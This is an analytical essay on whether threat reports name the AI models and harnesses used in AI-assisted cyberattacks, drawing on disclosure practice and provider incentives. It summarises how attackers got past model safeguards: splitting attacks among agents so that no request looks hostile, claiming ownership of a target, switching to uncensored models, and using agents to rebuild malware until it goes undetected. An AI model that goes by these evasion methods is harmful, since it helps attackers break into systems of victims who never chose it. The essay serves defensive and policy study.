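The account of the ShinyHunters case also describes how the attackers got access to AI services. During several break-ins, they stole keys to a victim's AI services, and they used one of them for about three weeks to attack other organisations. Anthropic did not name the key's owner. This seems right, because the owner was also a victim and readers would have learned little from the name about how the attack worked.

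### Google on Gemini and other companies' models

Several times a year, Google Threat Intelligence Group publishes a report on misuse of AI "including Gemini and other non-Google tools". Some of the cases in these reports therefore involve Google's own system, and others involve another company's. Google can be exact when it has telemetry. In May, for example, it specified which version of Gemini the PROMPTSPY malware contacted. It has also named competitors, as when it described a Chinese group that pooled Gemini, Claude and OpenAI accounts.

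Google was much vaguer in September about the attack that Mandiant investigated, calling the AI only "an AI coding chatbot". The attacker broke into an organisation's cloud systems and used a set of AI agents to steal thousands of passwords and keys belonging to third parties. According to CyberInsider, the attacker built and launched the operation in less than six hours. The agents followed instructions in plain text files for running scans, dealing with errors and changing internet addresses.

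CyberInsider's account contains no statement ruling out Gemini, like the one Google made in May about the zero-day. Some readers will suspect that Google was protecting its own product, and others that it was being polite about a competitor's, but there is no evidence for either guess. Once a company has publicly cleared its own model in one case, readers are bound to speculate when it says nothing in the next.

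eSecurity Planet's *Google Finds Chinese Hackers Running AI on Compromised Networks* describes another September case, in which UNC6508, a suspected Chinese group, installed an open-weight model inside the cloud systems of organisations it had broken into. This gave the group free computing power and let it avoid some of the monitoring that commercial AI services carry out. No provider could have monitored the model, so detection depended more on the victim's own security.

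Naming UNC6508's model would be unusually useful to defenders because it ran on the victims' own machines, unlike the models in the FortiGate campaign. An open-weight model consists of large files that a network owner can search for, so in such cases the model's name works as an indicator of compromise (a technical trace that lets defenders recognise an attack), although an attacker can rename the files.

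A third intrusion falls between these two. The National CIO Review's *AI Agents Are Taking Over More of the Cyberattack Workflow* describes an attacker who used a leaked GitHub access token to set up AI services and powerful computers inside a victim's cloud account. In such a case, the victim pays for the AI, and a provider searching its records would find the victim's account. A report that named only the provider would therefore leave out the most important part, how the attacker got in.

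### The November report and "exploit_agent"

On 16 November, Google Threat Intelligence Group published *Agentic Threat Activity Crosses a Significant Threshold*. The report describes what Google's analysts believe is the first cyberattack that AI ran from start to finish without human involvement (Otto, 2026, *Google says Russian-speaking hackers ran the first fully automated AI cyberattack*). Google calls the system behind the attack "exploit_agent".

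The system takes advantage of the time between a security fix's release and its installation. It continuously compares the code of widely used software before and after each patch, identifies the flaw from the difference, writes an exploit and runs it against targets. The attackers also had scripts for guessing passwords and for installing webshells, which are small programs that give an intruder lasting control of a web server. One script erased rival attackers' webshells.

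This is consistent with what Google had found two months earlier. CyberInsider reported that in September Google had not seen attackers run an automated process that found and exploited zero-days in real systems. Exploit_agent, as Otto describes it, works from patches, so it targets flaws that the software's maker has already found and fixed. That is easier than finding zero-days, but it is still a serious threat to anybody who is slow to update.

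Otto reports that attacks have crossed a threshold, but he doesn't name the models involved. He writes only that exploit_agent combines "frontier and locally hosted language models", where "frontier" means the most capable models available. If a frontier model on a company's servers wrote the exploits, that company's safeguards failed at the most important step, and the company may have records of it. If a local model wrote them and the frontier model only coordinated the agents, stricter safeguards at the big AI companies might have made little difference.

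Google's investigators may well know more than this. They found a configuration file with an instruction in Russian to enter API keys for "auto-exploitation" there instead of in a chat. Such a file usually shows which services the keys are for. That would not prove that the attackers used each service, but it would support saying so with moderate confidence.

Google described the hackers as Russian-speaking based on the same note and other Russian comments in the code. It did not name a group or a state. To identify victims, it relied on data from the attackers' server, which pointed to French websites in media, entertainment and education.

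### Talos and the unnamed assistant

*Keep going bro, you've got this*, published in August 2026 by Cisco's threat research team, Talos, draws on a large collection of prompt logs that attackers had left behind. Talos explains that such logs remain on machines running applications "such as Claude Code, CodeX, Cursor, or Gemini", so its researchers were in a good position to know which application each attacker had used. Yet the text of the case studies never names the model, referring only to "AI", "the model", "the assistant" or "the bot".

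The omission stands out because Talos reports other details so precisely. In one case, an attacker mined cryptocurrency on other people's computers by logging in to Deluge, a program for downloading files. Talos counted 814 accessible copies of Deluge, most of them with the default password "deluge", and up to 582 computers mining at once. It named the mining software and the mining pool. In another case, an attacker searched for web servers with a publicly known flaw and stole passwords and keys from them. Talos reported that the attacker's AI settings pre-approved 121 types of command and that the target list held 9,180 machines, but did not say whose AI the settings were for.

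Talos was also careful about how much the AI had contributed. It reported that AI was present throughout the cryptocurrency miner's servers, but that no recovered conversation connected the AI to the mining tools. It also disclosed that it had only instruction files and results for the password harvester, and no conversations. Talos handled contribution well, which is the hardest of the four questions about AI use, but left out the answer to an easier one.

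The missing names make it hard to assess the report's main finding, which is that safeguards gave little protection. Talos writes that this was not specific to one model or platform and that "it was across the board". It gives no breakdown by product, so readers have to take this on trust, and the behaviour in its case studies varies widely:

- One attacker wanted tools for flooding websites with traffic and already seemed to control nearly 2,000 Android televisions. The model objected more and more strongly, but only after it had delivered the basic tools.
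- A Spanish-speaking attacker was looking for weaknesses in small apps that run inside Telegram. The model resisted, and the attacker switched to an "uncensored" model, which did the work quickly. In at least one case the attacker's agent copied an app's database of more than 1,300 users.
- A Brazilian operator who may have been doing legitimate security testing got mixed results. The model refused to run one exploit against a live website without written authorisation, but in other conversations a claim such as "it's my own site" was enough.
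- The operators of a toolkit called Hephaestus met almost no resistance. They split each attack among many agents, so that no single request looked like an attack.

A reader of the report can't tell whether all the resistance came from one product and all the compliance from another, or whether the same product behaved in both ways. The first would show a difference in quality between companies, and the second would show that the product's safeguards are erratic. These problems need different remedies.

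Talos may have had good reasons not to name the AI systems. As the South Korean bank attacks showed, a log from Claude Code doesn't prove that a Claude model was used, and a careful author might prefer no name to a misleading one. Talos also could not always tell criminals from honest researchers. One person in its collection appeared to be working within the rules of a private bug bounty programme, and listing that person's AI tool among those used by attackers would be odd. Logs that attackers happened to leave exposed are also a poor basis for ranking products.

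These are reasons for careful wording, but Talos could have written "in Claude Code, with an unidentified model" where that was all it knew. It did publish other sensitive details. It named a mailing website whose operator it suspected of sending deceptive email, as well as the company in the site's registration records, and it gave the addresses of two live-camera services that an attacker had targeted. An accusation can damage a small company far more than a mention of Codex would damage OpenAI.

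### Harnesses get named more readily than models

The table compares six attacks and describes the AI system used in each as specifically as the account shown does. Amazon's and CrowdStrike's findings come from the cases described earlier.

| Attack and source | Model | Harness | Attacker | Victims |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hotel Wi-Fi espionage (Anthropic) | Claude, no version | Claude Code | Group linked to Midnight Blizzard | Type and region |
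| Six-hour credential theft (Google, through CyberInsider) | "AI coding chatbot" | Unnamed | Financially motivated | "An organization" |
| Attacks on French websites (Google, through Otto) | "Frontier and locally hosted" models | exploit_agent, Google's own label | Russian-speaking | Country and sector |
| Attacks on Telegram apps (Talos) | A censored and an uncensored model | OpenClaw | Spanish-speaking | One app named |
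| FortiGate break-ins (Amazon) | Two commercial services | Unnamed | Russian-speaking | Regions |
| South Korean banks (CrowdStrike, through Bot Mutiny) | DeepSeek v4.1-flash, GLM-5.3, Grok 4.6 | ARTEX, Claude Code | A 26-year-old in Guangdong | South Korean banks |

The accounts of two of the six attacks name the harness but not the model. Google's November report has further examples. Otto writes that Google saw attackers use two open-source harnesses, CAIRN and PentAGI, against an American aerospace organisation and organisations across Asia, but he doesn't name a model. In September, Google found an exposed server with a system for sorting more than 23,800 stolen passwords and keys. The server contained a folder called ".openclaw", which points to the harness OpenClaw but not to a model.

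Enough information about harnesses is public that Miessler built a second website from it, the Offsec Harness Index, which covers 154 open-source harnesses for attacking computer systems. According to Miessler, 14 of them have appeared in real attacks by 26 groups, and 7 are linked to confirmed breaches.

Reports may name the harness but not the model for practical reasons. The attacker installs the harness, so its name appears throughout the attacker's files, while a hosted model may leave only a line in a settings file. Defenders can also do more with the name of a harness. The tools in Google's November report leave traces that are easy to detect, and someone who knows that attackers use PentAGI can download it and study its traffic. Defenders can't do this with a model described only as "a frontier model".

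Commercial caution could be another reason, though none of these authors mentions it. Many harnesses are free projects by individuals, while the companies behind the leading models are large and often do business with the firms that write threat reports. This explanation fits the pattern, but the practical reasons fit it just as well.

Naming the harness is a poor substitute for naming the model, because the same harness can run models from different companies. Anthropic points out that tools like PentAGI give anyone who downloads them much of the structure that a suspected state-sponsored group used for its automated attacks in 2025. If anyone can get this structure for free, differences between the attackers who use it depend more on their models and skill.

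### Attackers, victims and technical traces

All six accounts include information about the attacker, and their publishers are generally willing to include conclusions they hold with limited confidence. Talos assessed with "medium confidence" that the password harvester was a French speaker, because the harvester's working notes were in French. It was sure that the cryptocurrency miner spoke Turkish, less sure that the miner lived in Türkiye, and it warned that language alone can't establish nationality. Stating its confidence let Talos publish useful conclusions without overstating them. Talos did not do the same for the AI systems, although it probably had better evidence about them than about where the miner lived.

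Reports usually describe victims by type instead of naming them. Anthropic describes "an airline" whose systems held tens of millions of passenger records, and an energy company where the attackers claimed they could control customers' home electric car chargers. This protects the victims, and other readers lose little, since an airline's security team can learn from the case without knowing which airline it was. Describing AI systems by type works less well. There are hundreds of airlines, but only a handful of companies make the leading coding assistants, so "an AI coding chatbot" puts all of them under suspicion.

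Most threat reports also include indicators of compromise. Amazon listed two internet addresses. Anthropic gave indicators for GTG-20006 and the names of its malware, such as PowerChrome and GiftDrop. Talos described a Deluge plugin called DownloadHelper and the text the attacker put in front of each hidden command. A defender could search for that text.

Details like these are the traditional reason for publishing a threat report, and AI may be making them less valuable. GTG-20006 used agents to check whether security products detected its malware and, when one did, to change and rebuild the malware until it was undetected again. Anthropic concludes that capable attackers can, at least in theory, get around a new detection faster than defenders can develop and deploy it. If that becomes common, a published file fingerprint may be out of date within days. The AI account used to rebuild the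 malware would then be a better target for defenders than the malware itself, and only the provider can close that account.

### What the provider did about it

A report that doesn't name the provider also can't tell readers how the provider responded. Readers of Amazon's report don't know whether Anthropic or DeepSeek closed the FortiGate attacker's accounts. CyberInsider's account of the six-hour credential theft doesn't cover whether the chatbot's maker knew about it or what the maker did. Talos describes attackers who used AI services over dozens of sessions but doesn't mention contacting any of the providers.

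Companies' reports on misuse of their own systems do cover the response, though often in general terms. Anthropic covers all its cyber cases in one sentence, which says that in each case it disrupted the activity, improved its safeguards and shared intelligence with authorities and industry partners "where appropriate". The National CIO Review summarises Google's response in September as stronger defences in its models, action against accounts, security testing and automated systems for dealing with threats. Neither description includes how long an attacker worked before the company noticed, which would be the most informative fact about its monitoring. Anthropic comes close when it reports that a ShinyHunters affiliate used a stolen key for three weeks, but it doesn't explain what ended that use.

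Unit 42's report on the Chinese-speaking attacker remains the best example, and it was not written by an AI provider. Because Unit 42 named Codex, it could also publish OpenAI's side. This was fairer to OpenAI than leaving Codex unnamed, and more informative than most of what providers publish about themselves.

### Reasons and rules

Anthropic says it publishes because it has "a responsibility to disclose malicious misuse of our services". That explains why it names Claude, but it doesn't settle how specific Anthropic should be about versions or what it should do when it comes across another company's model. Amazon and Talos named dozens of other products and gave no reason for leaving out the AI systems.

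Amazon, Talos, CrowdStrike and Unit 42 all worked from files that attackers had left behind, but only CrowdStrike and Unit 42 named the AI systems, and CrowdStrike also gave the version. The strength of the evidence therefore doesn't explain the difference. The type of author doesn't explain it either, since Talos, CrowdStrike and Unit 42 are all research teams at security companies. The difference seems to reflect each team's habits, or perhaps decisions by lawyers and managers that outsiders never see.

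A missing model name is hard to interpret because the author may not know which model the attacker used, or may know and have decided not to publish it. Google's UNC labels solve a similar problem for attackers. For AI systems, a short note such as "model unknown" or "model known but withheld" would be enough. If authors added these notes, Miessler could sort his 170 unnamed cases by whether the model was unknown or withheld.

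## What software vulnerability disclosure teaches about naming

Security researchers have argued for decades about how to publish flaws in other companies' products. Publishing a vulnerability (a weakness that an attacker could exploit) warns the product's users, but it may also help attackers. The usual compromise is coordinated vulnerability disclosure, in which a researcher tells the software maker about a flaw privately, then publishes it after a fix or a deadline. The published notice names the product and its maker. Coordinated disclosure is the obvious model for those who want threat reports to name AI systems, although AI misuse differs from a software flaw in several ways.

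### From private report to public advisory

The CERT Coordination Center (CERT/CC) at Carnegie Mellon University has coordinated disclosures since 1988, and CERT/CC's *The CERT Guide to Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure* (2017) draws on that experience. Combined with the stages in CERT/CC's *Phases of Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure*, it gives roughly this sequence:

1. A researcher finds a flaw and reports it privately to the product's maker, or to a coordinator such as CERT/CC if necessary.
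2. The maker acknowledges the report, checks that the flaw is real and decides how urgent it is.
3. The maker develops a fix, usually a software update, and the researcher confirms that it works.
4. The maker, the researcher or both publish an advisory, which is a public notice describing the flaw and the fix. If the researcher set a deadline and the maker has missed it, the researcher publishes anyway.
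5. Users install the fix.

The International Organization for Standardization publishes the main vulnerability disclosure standard for software makers, ISO/IEC 29147 (ISO, 2018), which it confirmed in 2024 and has since marked for revision. The European edition (ISO, 2020) lists 16 elements of an advisory, including the affected products, the remedy and credit for the finder. That edition treats a disclosure timeline as an optional part of a maker's policy, so researchers have had to set deadlines themselves.

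The template in CERT/CC's *Basic Vulnerability Advisory Document* has fields for the product, its version and its maker. It also has fields for four dates: when the researcher first tried to contact the maker, when the maker replied, when the fix came out and when the flaw became public. Readers can therefore see how long the maker took to reply and to release a fix. CERT/CC's *Public Awareness* also recommends that the researcher and the maker share a draft before publication, so that both can correct mistakes and neither is surprised.

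### Secrecy, full disclosure and the deadline

CERT/CC's *Disclosure Choices* sets out the older positions. Some software makers preferred to tell nobody about a flaw, or only their own customers, hoping to keep it from attackers and avoid bad press. Supporters of full disclosure published everything, often including working attack code, and some didn't warn the maker first. They believed that customers who knew about a flaw could protect themselves, demand a fix and make better buying decisions.

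For more than a decade, Google's researchers let software makers decide when to publish flaws, according to Google Project Zero (2019), the company's team for finding flaws in widely used software. Many fixes took over six months, and some flaws were never fixed. Attackers were independently finding many of the same flaws, so secrecy protected users less than makers had assumed. The team switched to publication deadlines, which it credits with faster fixes.

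Under Google Project Zero's 90+30 policy, a software maker has 90 days to release a fix for a flaw. If it does, the team publishes the details 30 days after the fix. If it doesn't, the team publishes them on day 90, although a maker that has nearly finished a fix can get 14 more days. When attackers are already exploiting the flaw, the maker gets 7 days instead of 90. In July 2025, the team counted 2,131 flaws with a 90-day deadline, 95 of which it had published before users could get a fix.

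Supporters of disclosure accepted a delay before publication, and makers gave up control of the timing. Project Zero later lengthened the delay in a trial that Willis (2020) announced, waiting the full 90 days even if the maker fixed the flaw on day 20. Willis (2021) still thought that publishing details did more good than harm, but acknowledged other people's concern about opportunistic attacks, and the team added the 30 days for users to install fixes. CERT/CC writes that most makers and researchers in traditional computing have settled on a reasonable practice of giving the maker some time before publication.

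The dispute over vulnerability disclosure was mostly about timing and technical detail. Even limited disclosure, CERT/CC's term for a halfway position that withholds attack code, gives users enough information to protect themselves. They can hardly do that without knowing the product's name.

In July 2025, Willis (2025) announced a trial in which Project Zero names the recipient of a flaw report and the affected product within about a week of filing the report, along with the filing date and the deadline. Technical details stay secret until the usual date. The aim is to alert companies that build the affected component into their own products, because they are often slow to pass on a fix. Willis argued that the announcement wouldn't help attackers, since everybody already knows complex software has flaws. The security writer Bruce Schneier had "mixed feelings" about the change (Schneier,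 2025, *Google Project Zero Changes Its Disclosure Policy*).

The trial was still running on 3 November 2026, when Google Project Zero's *Reporting Transparency* page listed 44 unfixed flaws that were still within their deadlines, 33 of them in Apple products. It also listed six overdue flaws, five of them in Google's own Android and Pixel products. Publishing Google's missed deadlines makes Project Zero easier to trust when it names a competitor.

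Software researchers treat the product's name as the safe part of a disclosure and the method as the dangerous part. The AI threat reports from Amazon and Talos did almost the opposite, publishing the attackers' methods in detail and leaving out the names of the AI products.

### The argument for copying the practice

Someone who wants reports to name AI systems could argue from software like this:

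1. A company's product has a flaw.
2. The company can fix it.
3. Users need to know the product's name to protect themselves.
4. So whoever found the flaw should publish the name, after a delay that gives the company time to fix it.

The argument is sound for most software that people install on their own machines, but every premise is weaker for an AI model used in an attack.

### Misuse without a flaw

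ISO defines a vulnerability as a behaviour or set of conditions that violates an explicit or implicit security policy. The first edition of the standard, ISO (2014), specified the user's policy. A flaw in a firewall lets an outsider do something the firewall's owner has forbidden. But the FortiGate attacker was the AI service's user, so the service was doing what its user wanted when it wrote the script the attacker asked for.

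The service may still have broken its provider's rules. Providers train models to refuse some requests, so a model that complies with one of them has in a sense failed. Talos described a model that sometimes accepted "it's my own site" as permission to attack a website, which seems like a weak safeguard. But most people who ask for help with a network script have a legitimate reason, and a coding assistant that refused them all would be useless. The operators of the Hephaestus toolkit exploited this by splitting each attack into requests that looked harmless. When an attacker uses a stolen key, the weakness may be in how its owner stored it.

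Unlike naming a product in a security advisory, naming an AI system in a threat report does not imply a defect. An author who uses the advisory format for a threat report should make clear whether a safeguard failed or the attacker used the system in an ordinary way.

The absence of a flaw in an AI system is a weak reason not to name it. When a maker tells Project Zero that a reported bug isn't a security problem or won't be fixed, the team publishes the technical details, because it sees no reason to apply disclosure restrictions to a bug that the maker doesn't treat as a vulnerability. The same reasoning works for AI misuse. If the attacker exploited a gap in the safeguards, disclosure practice favours publishing after a delay, and if there was no gap, publishing the system's name doesn't reveal one. The provider would have to argue separately for any other objection, such as unfair damage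 to its reputation.

### Safeguards that can't be patched

A software maker can usually fix a particular flaw permanently. *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features* (Piao, Li and Woods, 2025), which collected the disclosure policies of 264 AI vendors, found that AI providers are reluctant to promise this for safeguards. Google declined to treat jailbreaks (prompts that get a model to ignore its safeguards) as vulnerabilities, partly because "fully mitigating [it] may be completely infeasible". OpenAI argued that problems with a model's behaviour aren't standalone flaws that it can fix directly. These positions also spare the companies from paying rewards for such reports, but the companies are probably right that these problems are technically hard to fix.

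Fixes to AI models are also hard to confirm. With ordinary software, the researcher can often rerun the attack and see whether it fails. An AI model may respond differently to the same prompt each time. Suppose a provider tightens its safeguards, but a harmful request still succeeds in 10% of attempts. A tester who tries it ten times has a 35% chance of seeing only refusals and wrongly concluding that the problem is gone. The tester would need 29 refusals in a row to be 95% confident that the success rate was below 10%, and an attacker might still succeed by rewording the request.

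A deadline for a complete fix would therefore make little sense, because either the provider could never meet it or any small change would count. But providers can quickly close the attacker's accounts, look for related ones and adjust their monitoring. Accepting these partial measures would be consistent with software practice, because under the 2014 edition of the ISO standard, measures that only mitigate a vulnerability count as remediation.

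A better approach would give the provider a deadline to search its records, deal with any accounts it finds and answer the investigator's questions. Ninety days is too long. A threat report describes an attack that has already happened, so the closest parallel is Project Zero's seven-day limit for flaws under active attack.

### Victims who aren't customers

The people at risk from a software flaw are mostly the people who run the software. CERT/CC describes how, in 2004, it responded to a flaw in the most popular web browser by advising people to use a different one. The advice was controversial, but users could follow it. The victims of an AI-assisted attack never chose the model, so they can't switch to another, and the FortiGate owners had little use for the names Claude and DeepSeek.

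CERT/CC says the purpose of disclosure is to provoke action, usually by the people who run the affected systems. It accepts that public disclosure may be unnecessary when a product has few users and the maker contacts all of them. When an attacker misuses a hosted model, the provider is often the only party that can act against the account, and an investigator can reach the provider with one email. By this reasoning, notifying the provider privately would be enough.

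Cloud services have changed software disclosure practice, however. Customers can't install updates on a cloud company's servers, so they usually don't have to do anything when the company fixes a flaw. According to Microsoft's *Anatomy of a Cloud Service Security Update* (2022), a 2019 rule allowed cloud flaws to be listed in Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE), the industry's public catalogue of flaws, if customers or others in the industry had to act, and Microsoft published entries on that basis. Microsoft (2024) later announced that it would create CVE entries for all critical flaws in its cloud services, whether or not customers had to act, because it recognised "the value of transparency".

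The Stack's *Microsoft pushes patches for a trio of critical Azure vulnerabilities* describes three entries published under this commitment. Microsoft had found the flaws itself, patched them without users having to do anything, and knew of no attacks that had exploited them. Security researchers had complained for years that the big cloud companies kept such flaws quiet.

Microsoft's disclosures are the best precedent for naming AI systems, since a hosted model is also a service that outsiders can't repair. The name can therefore be worth publishing even if no reader can act on it immediately. CERT/CC gives two other reasons for telling the public about flaws: keeping a history of them and helping researchers study their root causes. Both apply to AI misuse, because nobody can study which safeguards fail if the reports don't identify the products. But Microsoft was disclosing real flaws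 in its own services, so its example supports Anthropic's reports about Claude more directly than it supports an outside report that names Claude.

### Models that nobody can recall

Waiting for a fix does not work with an open-weight model, because old copies will keep working after the maker releases a new version. Software updates also depend on people installing them, but most users want the safer version. An attacker who has downloaded a model has no reason to replace it with one that refuses more requests.

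CERT/CC has published a note about an AI weakness that no one was obviously responsible for fixing. It affected all classifiers (programs that sort data into categories) trained by gradient descent, a common method. The method's inventors didn't run the affected systems, and CERT/CC saw no easy way to work out which products contained such classifiers or who had built them. It concluded that the traditional model, in which the vendor is best placed to fix a problem, may not suit some problems with AI.

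A long delay before naming an open-weight model achieves very little if nobody can fix the problem. The maker should still get a few days to correct factual errors. Naming an open-weight model may also help defenders more than naming a hosted one, as in the UNC6508 case, where the model ran on the victims' own systems.

| Case | Who can act | Who else needs the name | Reason to wait before publishing |
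|---|---|---|---|
| Flaw in installed software | The maker, then users | Users | The maker needs to write a fix and users need to install it |
| Flaw in a cloud service | The cloud company | Usually nobody | The company needs to fix it |
| Misuse of a hosted model | The provider, sometimes a reseller | Usually nobody | The provider needs to close accounts and check facts |
| Misuse of a downloaded model | Whoever controls the machine it runs on | Network owners, if attackers run it on victims' systems | The maker needs to check facts |

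### What carries over

The analogy supports four habits that apply even when there is no flaw or complete fix, but it doesn't show that every threat report should name the AI system.

The most important lesson is to notify the provider before publishing. An investigator who has prompts, account names or times of use can help the provider find the attacker's accounts, and the provider can correct mistakes such as confusing Claude Code with a Claude model. The provider can also add facts from its own records, as OpenAI did for Unit 42. Project Zero's practice of naming the vendor within a week of reporting a flaw would work badly here, because an attacker who learned that investigators had contacted a provider could move to new accounts before the provider closed the old ones.

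An investigator who notifies an AI provider before publishing a report should set a deadline, because otherwise the provider could delay the report indefinitely by not replying. The deadline should be the same for every provider, so an investigator who waits seven days for Anthropic should also wait seven days for DeepSeek. Project Zero has extended its disclosure deadline in only 10 of 2,103 cases, which makes it hard for a software maker to claim that the team singled it out.

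Advisories name the person who found the flaw, which rewards researchers for reporting it privately first. Threat reports could easily credit the AI provider too where it had done well, as Unit 42's report did with OpenAI.

There should also be a public record. CERT/CC's four dates would work for AI misuse if the date the provider closed the accounts replaced the date of the fix. Readers would then know how quickly the provider acted, which the Amazon and Talos reports left out. Miessler's website could collect these dates if authors published them.

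### What AI companies accept today

An investigator can't notify a provider that has no contact for such reports. Piao and colleagues looked for a disclosure policy or security contact at 264 vendors, which they took from the research firm Gartner's product lists in nine AI-related categories. They found neither at 96 companies (36%), and only 48 (18%) mentioned AI-related problems in their policies. Companies that make models did better: 8% lacked any channel, and about half mentioned AI.

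Piao and colleagues classed 46 of the vendors as proactive because they gave some guidance on reporting AI problems, and 115 as silent because they accepted security reports without mentioning AI. The remaining 103 were classed as restrictive, nearly all because they had no reporting channel, although seven explicitly refused reports about AI.

The policies were much more welcoming to some problems than to others:

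| Problem | Policies that accept reports | Policies that exclude them |
|---|---|---|
| Unauthorised access to data | 9 | 0 |
| Model extraction (copying a company's model through its answers) | 9 | 1 |
| Prompt injection (hidden instructions that hijack a model) | 10 | 4 |
| Harmful or insecure output | 10 | 12 |
| Jailbreaking | 3 | 8 |

Few of the 264 vendors mentioned any given problem, so these numbers are small. Still, the policies tend to accept problems that harm the company or its customers, and to exclude the ones that matter most when a customer sets out to harm somebody else. Google gave another reason for excluding jailbreaks, saying that a jailbreak only "impacts a user's own session". That is reasonable for a curious teenager, but someone planning a break-in can use the session to start an attack on other people.

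A company may still want to hear about problems it excludes from its vulnerability programme. Google has a separate programme for reports of abuse, and Anthropic has expanded its bug bounty (a scheme that pays for reports of flaws) to cover weaknesses in its safeguards. OpenAI accepts reports about model behaviour through another channel but doesn't offer a reward. Companies whose policies don't mention AI may also accept AI reports in practice. One of them, the maker of the coding tool Cursor, has fixed prompt injection flaws.

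The study only runs to August 2025, and some policies will have changed since. The policies it covers were written for researchers who have found a weakness. Its list of 18 problem types has no separate entry for a real attack carried out with the company's model, although "policy violations" comes close. An investigator with an attacker's chat logs could easily end up with a form for describing how to reproduce a bug.

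### FLARE-AI

*FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) proposes a common form for reporting problems with AI systems. Longpre and colleagues compared 12 existing reporting systems and consulted 49 experts from 32 organisations. Researchers said they often didn't know where to send a report, and had to fill in several forms when a problem affected several companies. Longpre and colleagues also found little evidence that AI developers share such reports with competitors or make them public.

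FLARE-AI defines a flaw broadly enough to include misuse. The definition covers conditions that allow someone to violate a safety or security policy, and FLARE-AI also accepts reports of incidents that have already caused harm. The form starts with three yes-or-no questions: whether the problem has already harmed anyone, whether someone with bad intentions could use it, and whether it involves child sexual abuse material. If it involves such material, the form directs the reporter to specialised authorities and doesn't accept the report, because even possessing the evidence may be illegal. Otherwise, the answers determine which further questions appear, and only six fields are compulsory.

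The reporter can download the finished report or send it to several AI developers, government agencies and incident databases at once. Sending it to several developers would suit an investigation like Talos's, whose logs came from several attackers and may have covered several companies' models. It would also help an investigator who had found two models on one server and didn't know which had caused the damage.

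AI developers told Longpre and colleagues that they need to know the model, the version, the route of access and the location to deal with a problem properly. Most forms ask only for the model. A provider may therefore need a more specific name than the public does. Readers of a news story learn a good deal from the name "Claude", but Anthropic would want to know which Claude model the attacker used and whether they reached it through Anthropic's website, its API or another company's product.

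The FLARE-AI form also asks whether, when and where the reporter plans to go public. The developers and coordinators who receive reports said they need this information to set priorities, but of the existing forms, only CERT/CC's and Google's ask for it. FLARE-AI makes it easier to give notice, but it sets no deadline and leaves the timing to the reporter. It also doesn't store reports centrally, so a public record would depend on reporters choosing to send them to a public database.

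Security researchers tested early versions of the form on flaws they had already found, and their feedback led to changes. Longpre and colleagues have not yet measured whether the form leads to more reports or faster responses. They also acknowledge that they consulted mainly North American and European organisations. None of the seven AI developers on their list is Chinese, although DeepSeek's models appeared in the FortiGate campaign, the South Korean bank attacks and Unit 42's case.

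## Whether naming makes providers build better safeguards

Privately telling a provider about an attack lets it close the attacker's accounts. The accountability argument for also publishing the provider's name has four steps: the provider has some control over how attackers use its models; a public name allows customers, investors, courts and regulators to respond; their response costs the provider money; and building better safeguards is the cheapest way to avoid that cost.

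The provider of a hosted model has some control over its use, as the commercial models' refusals in the BOSSAI operation showed, but nobody can control how attackers use an open-weight model once they have downloaded it. *How Durable is Our Visibility into AI Cyberattacks?*, from the newsletter attacksurfaceai, predicts that attackers will leave hosted services if safeguards become too restrictive or if open-weight models become about as cost-effective. Better safeguards at one provider could therefore reduce misuse of its own models much more than they reduce attacks overall.

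### Who responds, and what it costs

Customers may not respond at all. Hydari, Liang and Telang (2024), in *Sound and Fury, Signifying Nothing?*, looked for lost sales after criminals stole 56 million card numbers from the American retailer Home Depot in 2014. They compared 188 stores that were within three miles of a branch of its main competitor, Lowe's, with 114 that were not, because angry customers could easily leave only if they had somewhere else to shop. They found no evidence that sales declined over the 20 weeks around the disclosure.

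The result is less precise than the paper's title suggests. The margin of error is consistent with a fall in sales of up to about 16% at the stores near a Lowe's, relative to the others. The estimate for customer visits is more precise and makes a relative fall of more than about 5% unlikely. The method would also not detect a fall that affected all stores equally.

Still, Home Depot's customers had their own card details stolen, and most of them apparently kept shopping there. A company that buys Claude or Codex for its programmers has even less reason to leave when a stranger uses the same product to attack someone else. The company may even prefer looser safeguards, because strict ones also block legitimate work.

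Companies often don't tell investors about misuse. Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues (2026), in *Whose Risks Count?*, matched 1,901 AI incidents to filings with the US Securities and Exchange Commission, in which companies must disclose risks that a reasonable investor would consider important. For half of the incidents, the company's filings did not mention that type of risk before or after the incident. The companies themselves reported fewer than 2% of the incidents.

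The filings covered cyberattacks and fraud better than most other harms, but they still omitted the risk type in 42% of cases of fraud, scams and manipulation. In most of these cases, a user or third party had misused the AI system, for example to run deepfake scam advertisements on Facebook. Allmendinger and colleagues point out that the harm then falls on the victims and rarely reaches the company. They did not measure costs, so they can't rule out that some incidents were expensive. Their sample also excludes private companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic.

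Courts and regulators can penalize a company even if its customers and investors don't care. Allmendinger and colleagues give two examples of companies that changed course under such pressure. Meta switched off face recognition on Facebook in late 2021, within a year of a $650 million privacy settlement. Cruise, a driverless car company, recalled the software of all 950 of its vehicles after an accident in October 2023. In both cases, the company's own system had affected identifiable people. In an AI-assisted break-in, an attacker uses the provider's system to harm the victim, which probably makes it harder to hold the provider responsible.

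### The penalty for candour

Suppose every public case costs the provider money. Better safeguards would reduce that cost, but publishing fewer cases would too, and would be quicker and cheaper. According to attacksurfaceai, providers share their findings only when it suits them.

A small model shows how outside naming affects this choice. A provider publishes a share *d* of its misuse cases, and outsiders name it in a share *o* of the rest. Each case then becomes public with probability

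*d* + (1 − *d*)*o*

Suppose a provider has ten cases, each of which would cost it $1 million if it became public. Publishing them all would cost the provider $10 million, whatever outsiders do. If it published none, it would lose money only on the cases that outsiders exposed.

| Share of unpublished cases that outsiders name (*o*) | Cost of publishing everything | Cost of silence | Penalty for candour | What a silent provider saves by preventing half its cases |
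|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $10m | $0 | $10m | $0 |
| 0.1 | $10m | $1m | $9m | $0.5m |
| 0.5 | $10m | $5m | $5m | $2.5m |
| 0.9 | $10m | $9m | $1m | $4.5m |

Outside naming lowers the penalty for candour, the extra amount a provider pays for being open, and gives a silent provider a financial reason to build safeguards. Preventing half its cases saves an open provider $5 million however often outsiders name it, but saves a silent provider nothing if outsiders never name it. If the safeguards cost $2 million, a silent provider gains from building them only when the rate of outside naming, *o*, is above 0.4.

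A provider can also monitor less for misuse, since it can't publish cases it hasn't found. Suppose it publishes every case it finds, then cuts its monitoring so that it finds 40% of cases instead of 80%. Without outside naming, its costs fall from $8 million to $4 million. With *o* at 0.5, they fall from $9 million to $7 million. Outside naming halves the saving, but the provider still saves money by monitoring less.

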